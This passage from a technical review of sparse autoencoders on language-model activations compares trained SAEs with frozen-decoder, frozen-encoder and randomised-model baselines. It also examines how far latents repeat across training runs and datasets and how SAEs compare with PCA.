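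The theory was tested on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. It predicts that a general feature lost to absorption should return in a large enough dictionary. For the Gemini model, the table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on such words, depending on their second letter.

| Latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | Latents for the specific prefixes |
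|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | none |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | yes, mixed with the direction for "a" |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | yes |

The general latent returns, as predicted. But Peng and colleagues had also raised k from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When they used k = 128 at every width, the dip disappeared. So an L0 that was too low may have caused most of the absorption, and undoing it may not have required a wider dictionary.

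About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Principal components with nearly equal variances can rotate freely from one sample to another, so the comparison with PCA is less informative than it appears.

A match in these tests meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In thousands of dimensions, that is far higher than chance would produce, so the SAEs do find related directions repeatedly. But the threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and the merged direction f₁ + f₂ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both f₁ and f₂. A dictionary that absorbed a feature could therefore still match one that separated it.

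## Sparse autoencoders on language-model activations

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so they judge it by comparison. At first they compared SAE latents with principal components and single neurons. Later they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, SAEs on trained language models with SAEs on untrained ones, and SAEs from different training runs with each other.

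The language models here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and most of the SAEs below learn to reconstruct it at a single layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

### Early comparisons with PCA and neurons

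*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE latents from small language models with principal components, independent components, random directions and the models' own neurons. A language model described when each latent or direction was active, then used the description to predict its activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On average, the SAE latents scored higher than the alternatives.

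In the same year, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found latents for DNA sequences and legal language, among other things. They also ran a control with a random transformer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the interpretability scores in that experiment clearly separated the two transformers.

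These early results are good evidence that sparse latents are easier to describe than principal components, but weaker evidence that the latents are the model's own features, because the test favours sparse codes. A principal component is non-zero on practically every token, so a description has to predict its value on all of them. If a latent is zero on 99% of tokens, the description only has to pick out the other 1%. To find out what an SAE learns beyond being sparse, we need to compare it with an equally sparse baseline that has learned less.

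### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison with three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, while the rest of the SAE trains. The frozen encoder keeps its random starting rows, which fix what each latent responds to, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and decoder direction. The soft-frozen decoder, described in the introduction, can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

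Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. They evaluated explained variance, automated interpretability and two other measures, including sparse probing. Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a known concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on that latent alone, or on the best five latents in a variant. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

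Causal editing uses the RAVEL benchmark. For example, to change the country that the model associates with Paris, the experimenter replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A learned rule selects which latents to replace. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

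The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token. The scores are averages over three random seeds, except for interpretability, which comes from a single run.

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
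| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | shown only in a chart | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The paper's abstract describes the baselines as matching trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72 on both for the trained SAEs. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one.

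The trained SAEs also did better in the significance tests than the abstract suggests. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs in 30 cases, across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 cases on explained variance, in 21 on one-latent probing and in 20 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, a small real advantage could easily miss significance, so the remaining cases don't show that trained and frozen SAEs are equally good.

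Still, the gaps are small, given that the baseline uses random directions. In probing with a single latent, an SAE whose decoder was frozen at random directions achieved 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues think the size of the dictionary explains this, since with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The frozen decoder's explained variance is also less surprising than it looks. By the estimate in the previous section, a step-by-step search over 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would explain roughly 70% of the variance in 160 steps. The frozen decoder explained less, presumably because a single-pass encoder is a poorer search method. It explained 57% when its directions were drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations and 43% when they were spread evenly in all directions,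 so some of its success comes from the covariance, which PCA also uses.

### What the editing score can detect

An edit that changed nothing would fail on the target attribute and succeed on all the others, so it would score about 0.5. At layer 12, the trained SAE exceeds that score by 0.22. The frozen decoder exceeds it by only 0.05, about a quarter as much, and the frozen encoder by just under two thirds as much.

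At the other two sites, the benchmark barely detects editing. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE scored 0.527 on editing, but one frozen-decoder SAE that failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, still scored 0.485. The near-ties at these sites are therefore weak evidence about frozen SAEs, and only the layer 12 results are a meaningful test.

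### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing at layer 12 and came close on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can't have learned the model's features. They calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of at least one latent is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They suggest that SAEs mostly make small adjustments to random directions, and they observed something like this in ordinary training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points.

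The calculation rules out a close match but not a partial one. Suppose a latent starts at the random unit vector r, and f is a feature direction perpendicular to it. The direction

    0.8r + 0.6f

has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore point each latent a good part of the way towards any feature.

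Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which leave less room for this. The table's third column gives the largest cosine similarity a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. All the decoders started from directions spread evenly in space.

| Required similarity to the start | Explained variance | Possible similarity to a feature | Probing, one latent | Editing |
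|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 0.85 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.43 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Probing scores hardly depend on the limit, which supports the claim that probing is a poor test of whether an SAE has learned the right directions. But letting the directions turn by up to 18 degrees (a limit of 0.95) raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, so the directions do matter for editing. Most of the benefit comes from this small turn, though, and the benchmark can't distinguish a decoder that points partly towards a feature from one that points straight at it.

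This fits Korznikov and colleagues' own conclusion. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design report how far it beats the frozen baselines on each measure.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Another control leaves the SAE alone and randomises the language model. Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on several versions of each model:

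- the normal trained model;
- the model at the start of its training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either with or without the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input);
- a control in which every token gets fresh random noise as its input vector, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the latent fired. The score was the probability that the model ranked a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, where guessing would give 0.5.

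The noise control scored near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 with a one-layer model. In the largest model, the scores overlapped, so this comparison no longer distinguished trained from randomised versions. Explained variance and other reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two versions.

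It may seem odd that a random network has anything to describe, but its input does. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of feature directions plus noise, so that x = Fa + n, where a is a sparse code. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

    Wx = (WF)a + Wn.

The feature directions change from F to WF, but the sparse code stays the same. A random layer therefore preserves whatever sparse structure the text already has, such as which word is present. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that a random nonlinear network may also make its input look sparser. They did not establish which effect explains the results on Pythia.

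Their measure of how specific each latent is to particular tokens did distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones. They took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens. The entropy is zero if the latent fires on only one token and grows as the activation spreads over more. In the trained model, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it stayed low, so their latents mostly detected one or a few tokens. A latent that fires only on the word "average" is easy to describe, which explains how random models can get high scores.

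The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents had no consistent relation to any token, so entropy alone can't measure a latent's quality. A latent is more likely to reflect something the model has learned if it has a good description and also fires on many different tokens.

Other tests also distinguish trained models from random ones. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input. They leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show it.

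### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If the data and the objective determined the latents, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights would learn the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Their inputs were the outputs of the sixth layer's feed-forward network, which adds to the residual stream.

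Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama-3-8B, the figure was 30%.

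Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve fitted to this share levels off above zero, so pooling more runs of this kind might never produce a complete list.

The overlap fell when the SAE had more latents or more of them were active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU and gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

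Latents found in many runs had better descriptions on average, but some found in only one run also had good ones, so a good description doesn't show that another run would find the same latent. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10, so the second SAE had reconstructed the same activations without learning that latent.

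### Good scores come before repeatable latents

The amount of training data affects the standard scores and the latents very differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with the least data. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, replacing the original activations with reconstructions preserved 99.3% of the language model's predictive performance when the SAE was trained on 5 million tokens, and 99.5% when it was trained on 500 million. Probing results were also close in most settings, and interpretability sometimes fell as the data increased.

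For individual latents, Ghosh and colleagues used the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose did. They also reported a weaker measure, the share of latents to which the encoder and decoder assign the same partner, even if the two latents are dissimilar.

| Gemma-2-2B SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
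| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

A shared partner alone is weak evidence that two latents respond to the same thing. In one pair with low similarity, the 5-million-token latent responded to the word "average" and the text around it, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

These percentages probably overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2,782 in one pair), which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem in earlier work that matched latents across layers of Gemma 2, where every SAE had the same random seed.

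Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random sample converges to the same latents as one trained on all the data. The theorem assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique up to reordering. The second assumption is identifiability itself, so the theorem shows what more data can achieve if the latents are identifiable, but doesn't show that they are.

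Training on activations chosen to be as far apart as possible, instead of on a random sample, gave higher interpretability in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. The chosen activation vectors were up to 29% longer on average than those in a random sample. So training on data that are less representative of the model's normal activity can raise the interpretability score.

### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

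The low agreement between runs resembles the behavior of the linear autoencoder, which always finds the same subspace but with arbitrary axes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs do the same. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

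On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder rows to match. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. Training on 10 billion tokens still left about 8% unstable.

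Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Their descriptions mentioned substrings more often (39% of the time, compared with 11%) and phrases less often. Removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency.

The unstable latents had different directions in every run but occupied a similar region. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how evenly the directions of each group spread over the available dimensions. The unstable latents effectively used 59–65% of the dimensions and the stable ones about 80%, though part of this gap may reflect the smaller number of unstable latents. The subspace that best captured the unstable latents of one SAE captured those of another almost as well. A classifier trained to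 recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on other SAEs.

As in the linear case, the subspace is more consistent across runs than the directions within it. But the two cases have three large differences.

The freedom to mix latents affects every latent that a linear autoencoder uses for reconstruction. In these SAEs, sparsity almost completely determines about half the latents, and the least repeatable ones contribute little to the reconstruction.

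A linear autoencoder's code can be rotated without changing the loss at all, whereas rotating an SAE's latents usually changes which ones are active and so changes the loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to separate local minima, which the narrow linear autoencoder doesn't have. Different runs could also stop at different points in a nearly flat region of the loss. None of these experiments shows which explanation is right.

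Finally, the shared subspace is large. The unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. The agreement between runs was closer than that, but knowing the shared subspace narrows down an individual latent much less than knowing which plane a vector lies in would in three dimensions.

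Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example in which part of the dictionary is hard to identify. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane, with eight features active on each input. Trained SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Like the polygons in the previous section, this dictionary violates the spark condition, so the uniqueness theorems don't apply to it.

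Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the unstable latents. Two latents match if they are within about 45 degrees of each other, so four evenly spaced latents would be enough to match every direction in the plane. If each SAE had spread 20 latents around the plane, nearly all of them would have reappeared. The latents must either cluster around a few directions or point partly out of the plane. The example shows that features confined to a few dimensions can produce unstable latents, but the mechanism involves more than choosing different axes for the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the example doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

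### Repeatable does not mean correct

Stability distinguishes a trained model from a randomly initialised one, which interpretability scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still had high interpretability scores. The latents that SAEs find repeatedly in the trained model therefore depend on that model's training.

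But repeatability by itself is not evidence that a dictionary is right. PCA gives the same components every time on the same data, and they still need not match the causes. The designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on GPT-2 illustrate the problem:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
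| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable latents across training runs, but it shrinks their activations and reconstructs less well. TopK recovered by far the most known features in the synthetic tests of Korznikov and colleagues, yet its latents on GPT-2 are among the least repeatable. At an explained variance of 0.86, L1 latents are still more repeatable than TopK latents, but almost three times as many are active. High repeatability does not show that latents are correct, since a strong bias in the objective can lead every run to the same wrong ones.

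Some of the instability is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the latents that were most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. The extra training also made some latents less repeatable, which suggests that the unstable directions help reconstruction a little. Building such an SAE takes several complete training runs, so the result doesn't show that a single run could achieve the same stability.

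### Changing the data: SAEs and PCA

A change of training data is a harder test than a change of starting weights, and here SAEs do clearly beat PCA. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues from the previous section, SAE directions matched across collections of text far more often than principal components, whose median match rate was 1%. In one pair of collections, only one used material from Wikipedia. When Peng and colleagues compared SAE latents by when they fired instead of by direction, 22–61% matched. More common features were more likely to match.

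Principal components therefore depend almost entirely on the data, and they change when the data change. An SAE's latents depend partly on chance even when the data are the same, but many of them appear again when the data change. We would expect this if some latents correspond to features of the language model and not to the statistics of one dataset. The experiment used text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so it doesn't show that SAEs on the residual stream would do equally well.

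Peng and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries can separate meanings that smaller ones combine. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, the electrical devices and the films had separate latents. Someone who saw only the mathematical examples for the smaller SAE's latent would have written a plausible but incomplete description.

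### Usefulness for practical tasks

Studies from 2025 mostly found that SAEs did not help with tasks more than simpler methods did. Korznikov and colleagues cite *AxBench* (2025), which found that even simple baselines steer language models better than SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and announced it was giving SAE research lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues also list studies in which SAEs generalised poorly from one task or setting to another.

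These results limit the case for SAEs but don't refute it. If the goal is to detect a known concept and labelled examples are available, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, can use the labels directly. An SAE must learn a suitable latent without labels, and it might not, since results differ between training runs. But researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE can suggest candidates, such as the latent for country names in court citations, which researchers can then test by other means.

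Many researchers had hoped SAEs would do more than this. Paulo and Belrose describe the original aim as listing every feature in a model, which might allow someone to check, for example, that the model will never lie. That check would need a complete list, but each of their own SAEs missed latents that another run found. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as the set of features the model really uses.
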